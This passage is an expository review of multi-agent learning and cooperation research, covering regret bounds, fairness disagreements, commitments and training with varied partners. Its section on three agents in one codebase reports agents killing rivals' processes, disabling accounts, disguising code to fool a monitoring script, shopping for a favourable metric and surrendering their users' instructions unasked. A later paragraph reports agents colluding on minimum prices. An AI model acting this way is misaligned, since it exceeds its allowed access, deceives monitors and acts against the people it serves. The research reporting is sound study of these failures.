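A partner who never forgives a first move may seem unrealistic, so Loftin and Oliehoek look at more tolerant ones. Earlier researchers had found algorithms that avoid adaptive regret if the partner is "flexible". With a flexible partner, Ann can learn what an alternative is worth in the long run by keeping to it for long enough and averaging her payoffs. The time she needs doesn't depend on what happened before.

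This excludes some ordinary learners. In fictitious play, Bob chooses the best response to the overall frequencies of Ann's past actions. Suppose he shares Ann's payoffs in the table, and she has played a1 for 1,000 rounds. If she switches to a2, he keeps playing b1 for about another 1,000 rounds. She earns nothing until he switches too, although a2 then earns her 2 a round. The time she needs to give a2 a fair trial therefore grows with the number of rounds they have already played.

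Loftin and Oliehoek therefore use a weaker condition. Bob's strategy is open-ended if each alternative has the same long-run value whatever has happened so far. Bob eventually forgives everything, but there is no limit on how long he takes. Fictitious play meets this condition when the players share all payoffs and the alternatives are single actions.

### The impossibility theorem

Even this much forgiveness is not enough. Take a game with N equal levers, where N is at least 3 and a match pays 1. Loftin and Oliehoek proved that for any learning algorithm Ann might use, Bob has an open-ended strategy that leaves her with an adaptive regret of at least

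½ [(N − 2)/N − δ]²,

where δ can be as small as one likes. With ten levers, this is close to ½ × 0.8² = 0.32. Ann could have averaged 1 by staying with the right lever from the start, but she averages at most about 0.68. As the number of levers grows, the bound approaches 1/2.

The proof shows how Bob can defeat each way of learning:

- If Ann always settles on one lever in the end, Bob works out when she will almost certainly have settled, and pulls at random until then. He also works out which lever she is least likely to settle on. From then on he pulls that lever whenever she has just pulled it, and otherwise keeps pulling at random. That lever would have earned her 1 a round, but she has probably settled on another, which matches one time in ten. She averages at most about 0.2.
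- If Ann never stops exploring, Bob works out how long she will probably stay with her current lever. He pulls at random for that long and joins her only if she stays longer. Any lever would earn 1 if she stayed with it for good, but she nearly always leaves too soon and averages about 0.1. Longer trials don't help, because Bob waits longer too.

Ann can also decide at random whether to settle or keep exploring. Bob then uses whichever plan is worse for her. The proof's lower bound on her regret is smallest when she explores forever with probability about 0.44, and even then it is about 0.36. The theorem states a simpler, slightly weaker bound.

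The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers all forgiving partners, but a learner may still do well with the partners it is likely to meet. To frustrate Ann, Bob has to know her algorithm, and if he also earns from matching, he has to give up his own reward, like Nachbar's "evil twin". He may not even be able to carry out his plan, because if Ann decides at random whether she will ever settle, his calculation of how long she will stay may never finish. Loftin and Oliehoek leave open whether some computable algorithm could succeed with every computable open-ended partner.

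### Limiting the partner's memory

One way to recover a guarantee is to limit how much of the past affects the partner. *Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries* (Nguyen-Tang and Arora, 2024) studies games in which actions also change the situation. It uses policy regret, a close relative of adaptive regret for a fixed number of episodes T. Against a partner with unlimited memory, the regret can grow in proportion to T, so the average regret per episode may never shrink. Limiting the partner's memory isn't enough on its own. But if the partner also has a fixed way of responding and responds similarly to similar strategies, the regret grows only with √T, so the average regret per episode falls by a factor of ten when there are a hundred times as many episodes.

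*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (2026) shows why it helps if a partner has a short, fixed memory. If the partner remembers only the last m episodes, its response stops changing once the agent has kept the same policy for m episodes, so the agent can then observe the policy's true value.

In repeated games, a player with a short memory can still preserve old information by encoding it in its recent moves. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, therefore require the influence of older events to fade. If two histories end with the same L rounds, a player's probability of choosing any given action may differ between them by a factor of at most 1/(1 − γ^(L+1)), where γ is below 1. Liu and colleagues proved that low regret is impossible without some such imperfection in memory. In experiments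 with games such as the stag hunt, agents that minimised the paper's version of regret reached more cooperative outcomes.

The condition can be very restrictive. One of their algorithms has a guarantee for two players only if γ is at most 1/8. At that limit, a partner that hunts stag with 80% probability after one history must do so with at least 70% probability after every other history. Strict tit-for-tat doesn't qualify at any γ below 1, because a single defection changes its probability of cooperating from 1 to 0.

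### Targeted learning

Powers and colleagues had already proposed a more practical approach, known as targeted learning. The designer picks a class of likely partners and requires three things of the agent:

- With a partner from the class, it earns almost as much as a best response would, after an initial period of exploration.
- With a copy of itself, it reaches a Pareto-optimal result.
- With anyone else, it earns almost as much as its maximin strategy guarantees.

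The first requirement ignores damage done during exploration, so an agent can meet it even with a partner who uses a grim trigger. The class can include every partner who reacts only to the last k rounds, which covers tit-for-tat. But the exploration needed grows exponentially with k, because a partner might be generous only after one particular sequence of moves. With two actions each, there are four possible sequences when k is 1 and about a million when k is 10.

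An agent can also teach its partner. In one game that Powers and colleagues describe, the row player earns more from "down" than from "up" whatever the partner chooses. But a learning partner would answer "down" with "left", which gives the row player 2, and "up" with "right", which gives the row player 3. The row player therefore does better in the long run by playing "up". In tests on many kinds of two-player game, an agent that began with a period of teaching did better than the other algorithms in nearly all of them.

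The requirement about copies relies on prior coordination. In the basic version of the algorithm, agents recognise one another because each plays one action for a set number of rounds and then a different action for the same number. An equally capable algorithm designed by someone else would not have this signal built in.

### Socially intelligent agents

Loftin and Oliehoek suggest restricting the partner's reasons for adapting instead of its memory. For example, one could assume that a partner uses a complicated strategy only if it expects simpler ones to do worse. If Bob is sure that Ann will always play a1, he has no reason to use a grim trigger, because always playing b1 is simpler and does as well. If he thinks she is equally likely to stick to a1 or a2, a strategy that adapts to her is reasonable. They also suggest a cognitive hierarchy whose lowest level never adapts. They leave finding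 algorithms with guarantees for such partners to later work.

Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, developed a more specific model, the socially intelligent agent. A group of agents is socially intelligent if its members meet two conditions:

- Consistency: over a game of T rounds with any partner, each agent's average external regret is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ.
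- Compatibility: when two members play together, with the same probability, their payoffs come within ε of some Pareto-optimal Nash equilibrium of the one-round game, meaning an equilibrium that no other equilibrium beats for both players.

Minimizing external regret is a poor goal for Ann, but here it describes how a sensible partner behaves. If she keeps to one strategy for long enough, a consistent partner will do nearly as well as a best response to it.

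An agent can meet both conditions by following an agreed equilibrium and tracking its own regret. If its regret gets too high, the agent switches to an ordinary no-regret algorithm for the rest of the game. When the equilibrium involves random choices, the limit on regret has to allow for bad luck. By Loftin and colleagues' formula, with payoffs between 0 and 1, two players who both follow the equilibrium have a 95% chance of keeping their regret below about 592 over 10,000 rounds. An agent can therefore tolerate an average regret of about 0.06 a round before it switches.

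The model suits coordination games better than social dilemmas. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium of the one-round game, so two agents that defect forever count as socially intelligent. Two tit-for-tat players earn twice as much but fail the consistency condition, because each would apparently have earned more by defecting.

Social intelligence also doesn't ensure that a stranger will be accepted. A group could begin every game with a secret sequence of moves and stop cooperating with anyone who got it wrong. Its members would still be consistent and compatible with one another, but an outsider who knew nothing else about the group could not work out the sequence.

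### Learning by watching a population

An outsider might learn the code by watching members play with each other. In *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024) calculated how many games the outsider would have to watch. Each player has a private type, which determines its payoffs. The outsider studies records of past games that include the players' types, then meets a new partner whose type it doesn't know. Loftin and his colleagues judge the outsider by its altruistic regret, which is how far its partner's payoff falls below what the partner would get in the Pareto-optimal equilibrium that is worst for the partner.

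Both conditions are necessary. Without compatibility, the population may consist of learners who reliably settle into bad outcomes, so even unlimited records contain no examples of good cooperation. Without consistency, members may punish a single wrong move forever, so the agent has to imitate them perfectly.

Suppose members identify themselves with a handshake of k rounds. With N actions each, there are N²ᵏ possible sequences of moves, and in the worst case an agent has to see nearly all of them. With two actions and a five-round handshake, there are 1,024 sequences. An agent that had seen half of them would fail the handshake about 48% of the time, and it would need to see about 971 to fail less than 5% of the time.

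After the handshake, a consistent population is easier to deal with. Loftin and colleagues propose that the agent "imitate, then commit":

1. Learn from the records how members behave in the first S rounds of a game.
2. Play like a member for S rounds, so that the partner cooperates.
3. Find a way of playing to which the partner's best response earns the partner at least as much, on average, as it earned in those rounds.
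4. Play that way for the rest of the game and let the partner adapt.

If the population is consistent over all T rounds and compatible within the first S, the partner's expected shortfall per round is at most

2δ + N^(2(S+1)) |Θ| S² log(K)/K + (2(T − S)/T + 1)ε,

where K is the number of recorded games and |Θ| is the number of types. The middle term is the cost of imperfect imitation. Its largest factor depends on S, the length of the opening, and not on T, the length of the whole game. With two actions, a five-round opening and a game of 100 rounds, the factor is 4,096. If the agent had to imitate members throughout the game, it would be about 6 × 10⁶⁰.

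Even after this enormous reduction, the bound requires about 36 million recorded games to bring the middle term down to 0.1 with two types, although an agent might manage with fewer in practice. The method treats every possible sequence of moves as unrelated to the others, whereas a real learner would probably notice that some sequences are alike.

*Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (Çelikok, Bandyopadhyay and Loftin, 2025) applies the same model and bound to AI assistants. In its example, a team leader spends weeks teaching an assistant to be considerate towards colleagues, but it keeps sending curt messages and dividing work unfairly. The colleagues stop mentioning their constraints, the assistant doesn't ask, and the team leader gives up on it. An assistant trained on conversations between people may never have seen colleagues withhold information like this, so it would have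 no good response to imitate. Çelikok et al. conclude that imitating people may be the wrong training objective, and that an assistant should learn people's preferences early and then behave in a way they can adapt to.

They don't test this with a real assistant, and their example doesn't fully fit the model. The guarantee assumes the partner keeps responding to the agent. A user who has left for good won't discover that the assistant has improved, so such a user is more like a partner playing grim trigger.

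### Learning to adapt within a game

A designer can train an agent with many kinds of partner and let it find its own rule for adapting, instead of giving it a fixed one. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues did this with small neural networks in a 100-round prisoner's dilemma in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026). Each player gets 1 if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 2 and the other loses 1.

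Each learning agent plays half its games with another learning agent and half with a fixed player. A fixed player has five randomly chosen probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each possible outcome of the previous round. The agent is not told which kind of partner it has, so it has to work this out from the partner's moves. It does so by in-context inference, adapting during the game while its network stays the same.

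The agents learned to cooperate with each other under both of the training methods that Weis and colleagues tried. When they told the agents who their partner was, or removed the fixed players, the agents ended up defecting. Further experiments with one of the methods explain why:

1. Agents trained only with fixed players learned to identify a partner and play a best response within the game.
2. The researchers froze one of these agents and trained a new agent against it. The new agent learned to extort it, by making cooperation worth the partner's while but keeping a larger share. For example, if Ann always cooperates and Bob defects a third of the time, she averages 1/3, which is still better than the 0 from mutual defection, and Bob averages 4/3.
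3. When two extorting agents trained together, each pushed the other to cooperate more, until both mostly cooperated.

An agent that adapts can be exploited. Two agents that each try to exploit the other's adaptation push each other towards cooperation, and end up better off than if both had defected. Cooperation was less reliable with the second training method, a standard one called A2C. Those agents moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later went back to defecting.

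This doesn't contradict the impossibility theorem, because the mixture of training partners acts as a prior. The learning agents trained together in one simple game, so the result doesn't test how they play with strangers. They also often defected once they had recognised a fixed player who would not retaliate as tit-for-tat does, so a trusting partner might do badly with them.

Language models can influence a learning partner too. In *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025) paired two copies of a small model, Gemma 2 2B. The first copy updated its network after every 20-round game. The second updated only after every five games, so it could learn how its own play changed its partner. The second copy learned to exploit its partner in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, but in the stag hunt it guided both towards the better outcome.

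### Whether real partners fit the assumptions

Loftin and colleagues doubt that most people follow a no-regret algorithm. They think people are more likely to track how a partner has behaved so far and respond to that, much as in fictitious play. They therefore propose a weaker version of consistency, which requires an agent to do only about as well as fictitious play would have. The bound for imitating and then committing uses the stronger version. Compatibility is more plausible for people who share a workplace or profession, since they regularly manage to work with new colleagues.

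The evidence on language models is mixed. *Do LLM Agents Have Regret?* (2024) found that models' average regret kept falling in many repeated games and other decision problems, but not in all. In *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (October 2026), Huynh, Pham and colleagues reported that five newer models adapted very little: GPT-5.6 Luna, Grok 4.20, Claude Haiku 4.5, Qwen3-235B and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite.

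Six players start with 40 units each and play ten rounds. In each round, a player can pay 0, 2 or 4 units into a common pool. If the total reaches 120 units, the players keep what they have left. Otherwise, they lose everything with probability p. Four of the five models paid in about a sixth of the target at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also paid when p was zero, even though paying could then only reduce what they kept.

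Huynh and colleagues then had each model play with five programs that followed fixed rules. If the programs never pay, the pool can't reach 120, so the best response is to pay nothing. With p at 0.5, a player who pays a sixth of the target ends up with 10 units on average, compared with 20 for a player who pays nothing. No model consistently chose the best response. Several models correctly identified the plan with the higher expected payoff when asked separately, but their payments hardly changed.

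Ten rounds is a short time to learn, and the Qwen and Grok versions used don't reason before answering. Stronger models may adapt better. But these results don't support treating present models as no-regret learners, even when they cooperate well with copies of themselves. Success within one group also doesn't ensure success between groups. In games that mixed two models, one player that stopped paying in the last round often caused players who had each paid exactly their share to miss the target.

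## When the agents want different things

Agents that are willing to cooperate may still disagree about what is fair. This can happen in mixed-motive games, where the agents' interests partly agree and partly conflict. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of two players who want to attend the same concert, but one prefers Bach and the other Stravinsky.

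| | Bob: Bach | Bob: Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Ann: Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Ann: Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Meeting at either concert is an equilibrium, and both equilibria are Pareto-optimal. To choose between the concerts, one can use a welfare function, a rule that scores an outcome for the pair as a whole. Three well-known rules give three different answers:

- Utilitarian: maximise the total payoff. They go to Bach, which has a total of 5 against 4.
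- Egalitarian: maximise the payoff of whoever is worse off. They go to Stravinsky, where that player gets 2 instead of 1.
- Nash: maximise the product of the payoffs. They toss a coin that both can see, which gives them averages of 3 and 1.5. The product is 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert.

Suppose Ann's designer is a utilitarian and Bob's is an egalitarian. Ann goes to Bach, Bob goes to Stravinsky, and they both get 0. If the principles were swapped, Ann would go to Stravinsky for Bob's sake and Bob would go to Bach for Ann's, so they would still get 0.

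Agents that maximise their own expected payoff have the same problem. Ann should give way only if she is more than two-thirds sure that Bob will go to Stravinsky, and Bob should give way only if he is more than two-thirds sure that Ann will go to Bach. If each thinks the other is equally likely to go to either concert, Ann goes to Bach and Bob goes to Stravinsky. Risk dominance doesn't favour either concert, because the product of the two players' losses is 4 at both.

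The problem is easier if the game is symmetric, with payoffs of (3, 2) at one concert and (2, 3) at the other. Choosing the concert by tossing a coin that both players can see then gives each an average of 2.5, and no impartial welfare function ranks any other plan higher. Impartiality also rules out some unreasonable demands in asymmetric games. If the choice is between (15, 10) and (1, 11), nobody can defend the second option impartially, since swapping the players' payoffs in the first gives (10, 15), which is better for both players than (1, 11). But in Ann and Bob's game, impartial people can defend either concert.

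Without a shared coin, even the symmetric game is difficult, because players who randomise independently in equilibrium average only 1.2 each. Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, tested 13 language models on one-shot games of this and other kinds. They told each model that its partner was a copy of itself, and scored the results so that 0 matches the worst symmetric equilibrium, 1 is the best possible joint result and −1 is the worst. GPT-5.6 Luna scored 0.86 to 1.00 in four of the seven kinds of game, but only 0.47 to 0.60 in the battle of the sexes and two social dilemmas. Some smaller models scored well below 0 in the battle of the sexes, including Gemma 4 e4B at −0.88. In that game one player has to insist while the other gives way, and Sinishaw and colleagues attribute the low scores to copies having no way to take different roles.

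### Choosing an equilibrium and a prior

The same difficulty arises between companies whose AI agents will act for them over a long period. One can treat the companies as players in a larger game and the agents they release as their moves. Ideally, the companies would agree on a welfare function and each release an agent that pursues it and penalises departures from it, but two problems would remain.

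One problem is equilibrium selection, because different pairs of agents can maximise the same welfare function. Suppose both companies accept average payoffs of 3 and 1.5 for repeated concerts, and both build agents that alternate between Bach and Stravinsky. If one agent starts with Bach, the other starts with Stravinsky, and neither adjusts, they go to different concerts every time. Repetition also gives the companies more to disagree about, because patient players can sustain any mixture of the two concerts as an equilibrium by threatening to punish departures from it. This is possible because every mixture gives Ann more than the 1.33 and Bob more than the 0.67 that each can guarantee alone.

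The other problem is prior selection. Agents often have private information, such as what they can do or have committed to, and each needs a prior over the other's private information. Separately built agents may have different priors, and the mismatch can lead to bad outcomes even if each prior is reasonable.

For example, suppose one agent, the threatener, demands a payment worth 3 from another, the target, and threatens it with a loss of 10 if it refuses. The target can't tell whether the threatener has bound itself to carry out the threat. It should pay if it thinks the probability that the threatener has done so is above 0.3. A threatener that can bind itself does so only if it expects the target to pay.

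| Threatener's prior | Target's prior | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | The target pays |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | The threatener expects a refusal and doesn't commit |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | The threatener commits, the target refuses, and the damage is done |

In the last case, the threatener assumes that the target shares its prior, so it expects the target to pay. The target expects to lose 10 × 0.2 = 2 by refusing, which is less than the payment, so it refuses. Both end up with the result they least wanted. A common prior would prevent the damage, but that assumption is hard to justify for agents from different developers. A common prior also wouldn't make the result fair, because with a shared prior of 0.5 the threatener extorts the payment.

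One objection is that agents don't choose their beliefs, so changing a prior to suit a partner looks like a kind of self-deception. But the evidence often leaves many priors reasonable, especially about another agent's private information, which is hard to learn from its behaviour. Also, the "beliefs" of an AI system with limited reasoning may just be a complicated property of its neural network. A developer who picks the network's design and training data already influences those beliefs.

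This reply seems right, but the choice among reasonable priors isn't neutral. The target benefits if everyone thinks commitment is unlikely, so it has a reason to understate its estimate, and the agents can't safely just report their estimates and average them. The developers could instead agree on a measure L of how badly a probability p fits the data H that both agents have seen, and have both agents use

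p* = the value of p that minimises L(p, H).

Neither agent can then gain by misreporting its opinion, although the developers still have to agree on L.

Developers who can agree on all this may still want separate agents instead of building one together, for reasons such as avoiding a single point of failure or a concentration of power. They may also be able to agree on a procedure for a few high-stakes encounters but not on everything their agents will do.

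### Agents trained on different ideas of fairness

*Multi-agent learning in mixed-motive coordination problems*, an early draft of the research on normative disagreement by Stastny, Treutlein and colleagues, tests what happens when agents with incompatible principles play the concert game repeatedly. In one experiment, the researchers trained the agents with a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which learns one strategy that maximises a chosen welfare function and another that punishes the partner for departing from it. Some agents maximised the total payoff, while others also gave weight to avoiding unequal payoffs. The table gives averages over 40 training runs.

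| Pairing | Player 1 | Player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Two utilitarian agents, trained together | 3.97 | 1.01 |
| Two utilitarian agents, trained separately | 3.87 | 0.97 |
| Two inequality-averse agents, trained separately | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| One of each | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Pairs of agents with different principles got nothing, regardless of which player had which principle. Separate training did little harm by itself, since separately trained agents with the same principle still coordinated almost perfectly.

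Disagreement can also arise when nobody has chosen a principle. Stastny and colleagues tried a second method, learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), in which each agent takes account of how its own changes affect what its partner learns. Different runs settled on always playing Bach, always playing Stravinsky, or alternating. Agents averaged 2.69 and 1.34 with their training partners, but 1.30 and 0.70 with agents from other runs, which is about what they would have earned by randomising independently in equilibrium.

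In the prisoner's dilemma, LOLA agents from separate runs did cooperate. The game has only one cooperative outcome, so they could not disagree about how to cooperate. Researchers often use such games to test whether a learning method leads to cooperation, but a method that does well in them can still fail when there is more than one way to cooperate.

Stastny and colleagues also built a more complicated test, an asymmetric version of the Coin Game, which is played on a grid. Two coins appear at a time. Both players must move onto the Cooperation coin together to take it, while the Disagreement coin can be taken only by the player of the matching colour. Always taking the Cooperation coin gives the highest total reward but favours one player. An agent that cares about equality therefore expects the disadvantaged player to take a Disagreement coin occasionally. A utilitarian agent sees this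 as cheating and punishes its partner, who meant it as a fair correction.

In this game, a score of 0 means that cooperation failed, and a score of 1 means that the pair did as well as possible by at least one of the two welfare functions. Separately trained utilitarian agents scored 0.82 when paired with each other. When a utilitarian agent was paired with an inequality-averse one, they scored 0.12 with the roles assigned one way and 0.92 with the roles swapped.

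### Adapting to the partner's norm

Stastny and colleagues propose that agents should be norm-adaptive, meaning able to follow different norms in different circumstances. A norm here consists of a way of playing, a test for departures from it, and a response to them. Their adaptive agent has a set of acceptable welfare functions instead of a single one:

1. It starts by following one function from the set.
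2. If the partner seems to be following a different welfare function, it draws again from the set.
3. If the partner's behaviour looks like real defection, it punishes, as before.

Checking for disagreement first prevents the agent from punishing a partner who is trying to be fair. In the concert game, agents failed to coordinate only if their sets had no welfare function in common. Two agents that accept the same two functions and draw at random after each miss have a 50% chance of agreeing on each try, so they miss once on average. In the Coin Game pairing that had scored 0.12, replacing the inequality-averse agent with an adaptive one raised the score to 0.69.

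However, an adaptive agent is easy to exploit. The early draft shows this with a protocol in which each agent announces the principles it accepts. If the lists overlap, the agents pick a shared principle at random. Otherwise, each follows its own default. So if Ann accepts both principles and Bob accepts only equality, they will always end up at Stravinsky.

| | Bob accepts only utilitarian | Bob accepts only equality | Bob accepts both |
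|---|---|---|---|
| Ann accepts only utilitarian | 4, 1 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Ann accepts only equality | 0, 0 | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |
| Ann accepts both | 4, 1 | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 |

If both agents accept both principles, Ann averages 3 and Bob averages 1.5. But if the other stays flexible, Ann can get 4 by accepting only the utilitarian principle, and Bob can get 2 by accepting only equality. If both do this, they get nothing, and they are back in the original conflict, now over principles instead of concerts. The same protocol doesn't have this problem in a game with two equally good levers, because accepting both levers always earns 1 and nobody can do better by insisting on one.

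How flexible an agent should be depends on its beliefs about its partner. Suppose Ann thinks Bob will insist on equality with probability a, and will otherwise accept either that or the utilitarian principle. Flexibility earns her 2a + 3(1 − a), while insisting on the utilitarian principle earns her 4(1 − a). Flexibility is better if a is above 1/3, and the same threshold applies to Bob. An agent should therefore be flexible if it expects many partners to insist on one principle, but if most partners are flexible, it has an incentive to insist.

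### Three agents in one codebase

*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, August 2026) describes a similar conflict between language-model agents in a realistic experiment, inspired by behaviour the company had seen in real use. Three instances of the same model each had to rewrite a program on a shared machine in another programming language, but their instructions named different languages. Nobody told them about one another, and they had four hours.

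Besides being uncertain about the others' strategies, the agents therefore did not know what the others wanted or, at first, that there were any others. When they noticed that someone was undoing their work, instances of every model quickly assumed deliberate interference, although the cause was contradictory instructions. They wrote scripts that repeatedly killed the others' processes, disabled the others' accounts, and disguised their own code. Opus 4.6 planned to make its Rust program report itself as TypeScript so that a rival's monitoring script would leave it alone.

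Anthropic ran 120 episodes with each model and sorted them by how the conflict ended. In some, one agent locked the others out. In others, all but one gave up, or all of them agreed to a truce. Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of its episodes, while most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly settled within two hours.

Mythos 5 had a high truce rate, but instances of the Mythos models often locked the other agents out first and restored their access later. Anthropic warns that more capable models can take forceful action sooner. The agents made peace once they recognised that the others had conflicting instructions and were not hostile. They then left apologies in files or in the notes attached to code changes, removed their malicious code, and asked a human to decide.

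In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents settled the matter themselves with a performance contest between the languages, and the losers handed over the codebase. One agent working in Rust looked for a measure that the others would accept as neutral but that Rust would probably win, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The choice of measure played the same role as the choice of welfare function in the concert game, and the agent that proposed it gained an advantage. The losers also gave up their instructions without asking their users, who may not have wanted the agreement.

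These agents were copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to understand each other's apologies and proposals. They could also leave messages on the shared machine. The results therefore show how agents can recover from a conflict when they can communicate, but are less informative about agents that must act before they can do so.

### When others may be using AI

People also have to guess how others will decide, and AI advice makes this harder. *Cooperation and Coordination When Others May Use AI* (Atella-Suri and Kube, 2026) reports an online experiment at the University of Bonn with 241 participants. It mainly compares two conditions of about 80 people each, none of whom could use AI. In one condition, participants knew that nobody else in their group could use it either, while in the other they knew that some group members might be using it.

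Participants played two games in groups of four, once each. In the public goods game, each person had 20 tokens and could put some into a common pool. Every token in the pool paid 0.4 to each member, so contributing was good for the group but cost the contributor money. In the weakest-link game, each person had 20 hours to divide between a private project and a group project. The payoff was

20 − g + 1.6 × (the smallest contribution in the group),

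where g is the person's own contribution. If everyone gives 20 hours, each earns 32. If nobody gives any, each earns 20, and someone who gives 20 hours while another member gives none earns nothing.

| | Others can't use AI | Others may use AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens contributed | 9.53 | 7.39 | −22% |
| Hours contributed | 12.62 | 10.40 | −18% |

In the weakest-link game, participants expected the others to give fewer hours (9.41 on average, compared with 11.38). They also felt less close to group members who might be using AI. Atella-Suri and Kube had predicted the fall in the public goods game, but they had expected more effort in the weakest-link game, because AI might help others see that high effort is best for everyone.

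A small loss of confidence can justify giving less. An extra hour is worthwhile only if the probability that all three others will give at least as much is above 1/1.6, or 62.5%. If their choices are independent, each of them has to be about 85% likely to do so. The participants also had good reason to be unsure what AI would advise. When the researchers asked two chatbots about the weakest-link game 100 times each, ChatGPT 5.3 Instant recommended giving nothing 81 times, while Gemini 3 Fast recommended giving all 20 hours 95 times.

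The evidence for both falls is fairly modest, with p-values of 0.042 and 0.031. The experiment also measured the effect of *possible* AI use, since participants never learned whether anyone had used it. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026), by contrast, concludes that behaviour, not identity, drives cooperation in groups that mix people and AI agents. The two findings are compatible if people rely on their opinion of AI only until they see how the others behave, because participants in the Bonn experiment had to decide before seeing anything.

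### What talking and commitments would change

If Ann and Bob could talk before the concert, they could agree on which to attend or toss a coin together. Neither would then have a reason to break the agreement, since each wants to be where the other is. But agreeing beforehand is a form of prior coordination, so this solves an easier problem than the one strangers face.

Talking doesn't always help, because each agent may announce its own favourite and wait for the other to give way. *Strategic Communication and Language Bias in Multi-Agent LLM Coordination* (2025) reports that in *battle of the sexes* experiments in English and Arabic, Llama 4 agents often did slightly better without communication, especially in one-shot games. Communication can also help agents at other people's expense. When Anthropic gave agents selling the same product a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum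 prices by the third round.

Binding agreements have a larger effect in social dilemmas. Tewolde's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* describes tests in which six language models played such games and were scored from 0 for universal defection to 1 for full cooperation. They averaged 0.072 with no help, 0.587 when they played each other repeatedly, 0.695 when they could let a mediator choose for them, and 0.801 when they could sign contracts that moved payoffs between them. The benefit may be smaller in games like Ann and Bob's, where the players must first agree on which outcome the contract should secure.

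Even agents that can read each other's code may fail to agree. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, imagine two assistants arranging a meeting. The first slot is worth 3 to one side and 1 to the other, the second slot reverses these payoffs, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants choose different slots, both sides get 0. Each assistant may expect the other's program to demand its favourite slot but give way to a partner that never gives way. The best response is then never to give way, and if both assistants do this, no meeting takes place.

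DiGiovanni and colleagues therefore add a renegotiation step. Each program first works out what would happen by default. If the result is wasteful and both programs propose the same improvement, such as the third slot, they carry it out. Otherwise they follow their defaults. Under some assumptions, including that nobody punishes a partner for being willing to renegotiate, a player never expects to lose by accepting at least the lowest payoff it could get in any efficient outcome. Here that guarantees each side 1, which is better than nothing, but their total of 2 is half of what they would share in either of the first two slots.

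According to Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, joint commitments can also fail because each agent expects to do better without one. In their version of chicken, a driver who drives straight while the other swerves gets 5, and the other gets 1. Tossing a coin to decide who swerves would give each driver 3 on average. But if each expects the other to swerve anyway, each expects 5 without the toss, so both refuse it, drive straight and crash.

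They propose replacing the game with one in which each outcome is better for at least one driver than the matching outcome in the original game, and worse for neither.

| What the drivers choose | Original payoffs | Replacement payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only driver 1 dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only driver 2 dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. This leaves every best response unchanged, so the drivers have no reason to play differently, and they don't need to agree on who would have won. The extra value comes from conceding, an action that driver 2 would never normally take. It gives driver 1 a payoff of 8 and driver 2 nothing. When only driver 1 dares in the replacement game, driver 2 concedes in the real one and driver 1 transfers 3 to driver 2 in return.

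The drivers need a way to make binding payments, and both have to adopt the scheme before they play. This is still prior coordination, although it is less demanding than agreeing on who should swerve. The drivers may also have several replacement games to choose from and prefer different ones. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments made beneficial replacements much more common but tended to make it harder to settle on one.

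## Training with many partners and testing with new ones

Designers of cooperative agents often generate a varied set of practice partners and train an agent as a best response to all of them, instead of deriving a strategy from principles. During play, the agent infers which kind of partner it has met. This suits ad hoc teamwork, where the partner may be a person or an old program that nobody built to play with strangers. The practice partners act as the agent's prior, so designers set its expectations when they select those partners.

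### Fictitious co-play

Strouse, McKee and colleagues, in *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (2021), introduced a simple version called fictitious co-play. It has two stages:

1. Train 32 agents separately by self-play. Save a copy of each before training, when it reaches half its final score, and at the end, which gives 96 partners.
2. Keep these partners fixed and train a new agent with partners drawn at random from among them.

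Separately trained partners settle on different conventions, and copies of them saved earlier in training stand in for people who are still learning the game. In Overcooked, an agent trained with all these partners delivered an average of 10.6 soups when paired with a program that imitates people. The average fell to 4.7 when the earlier copies were left out of training.

In a further test, 114 people each played 20 one-minute games with agents trained in different ways. They scored highest with the co-play agents and preferred them to all the others, including agents that had practised with a model of human play. People often stood still, which the co-play agents had encountered in training but ordinary self-play agents had not. Strouse and colleagues warned that more complex games might need an unrealistic number of practice partners.

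### Best responses and fellow coordinators

In the lever game, training with self-play partners doesn't teach an agent to pull the odd lever. None of these partners ever pulls it, so the best response is to ignore it too, and two agents trained this way match only one time in nine. Adding more self-play partners doesn't help, because they won't pull the odd lever either.

Repeating the game doesn't help either. Suppose it lasts ten rounds and each player sees the other's choices. If partners never change levers, the best response is to guess in the first round and copy the partner from then on. But if two copiers meet and choose different levers in the first round, each moves to the lever the other just left, so they swap levers every round and never match.

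| Pairing | Expected total over ten rounds |
|---|---|
| A copier and a partner that never changes its 1-lever | 1/9 + 9, about 9.1 |
| Two copiers | 10 × 1/9, about 1.1 |
| Two agents that always pull the odd lever | 9.0 |
| A copier and an agent that always pulls the odd lever | 8.1 |

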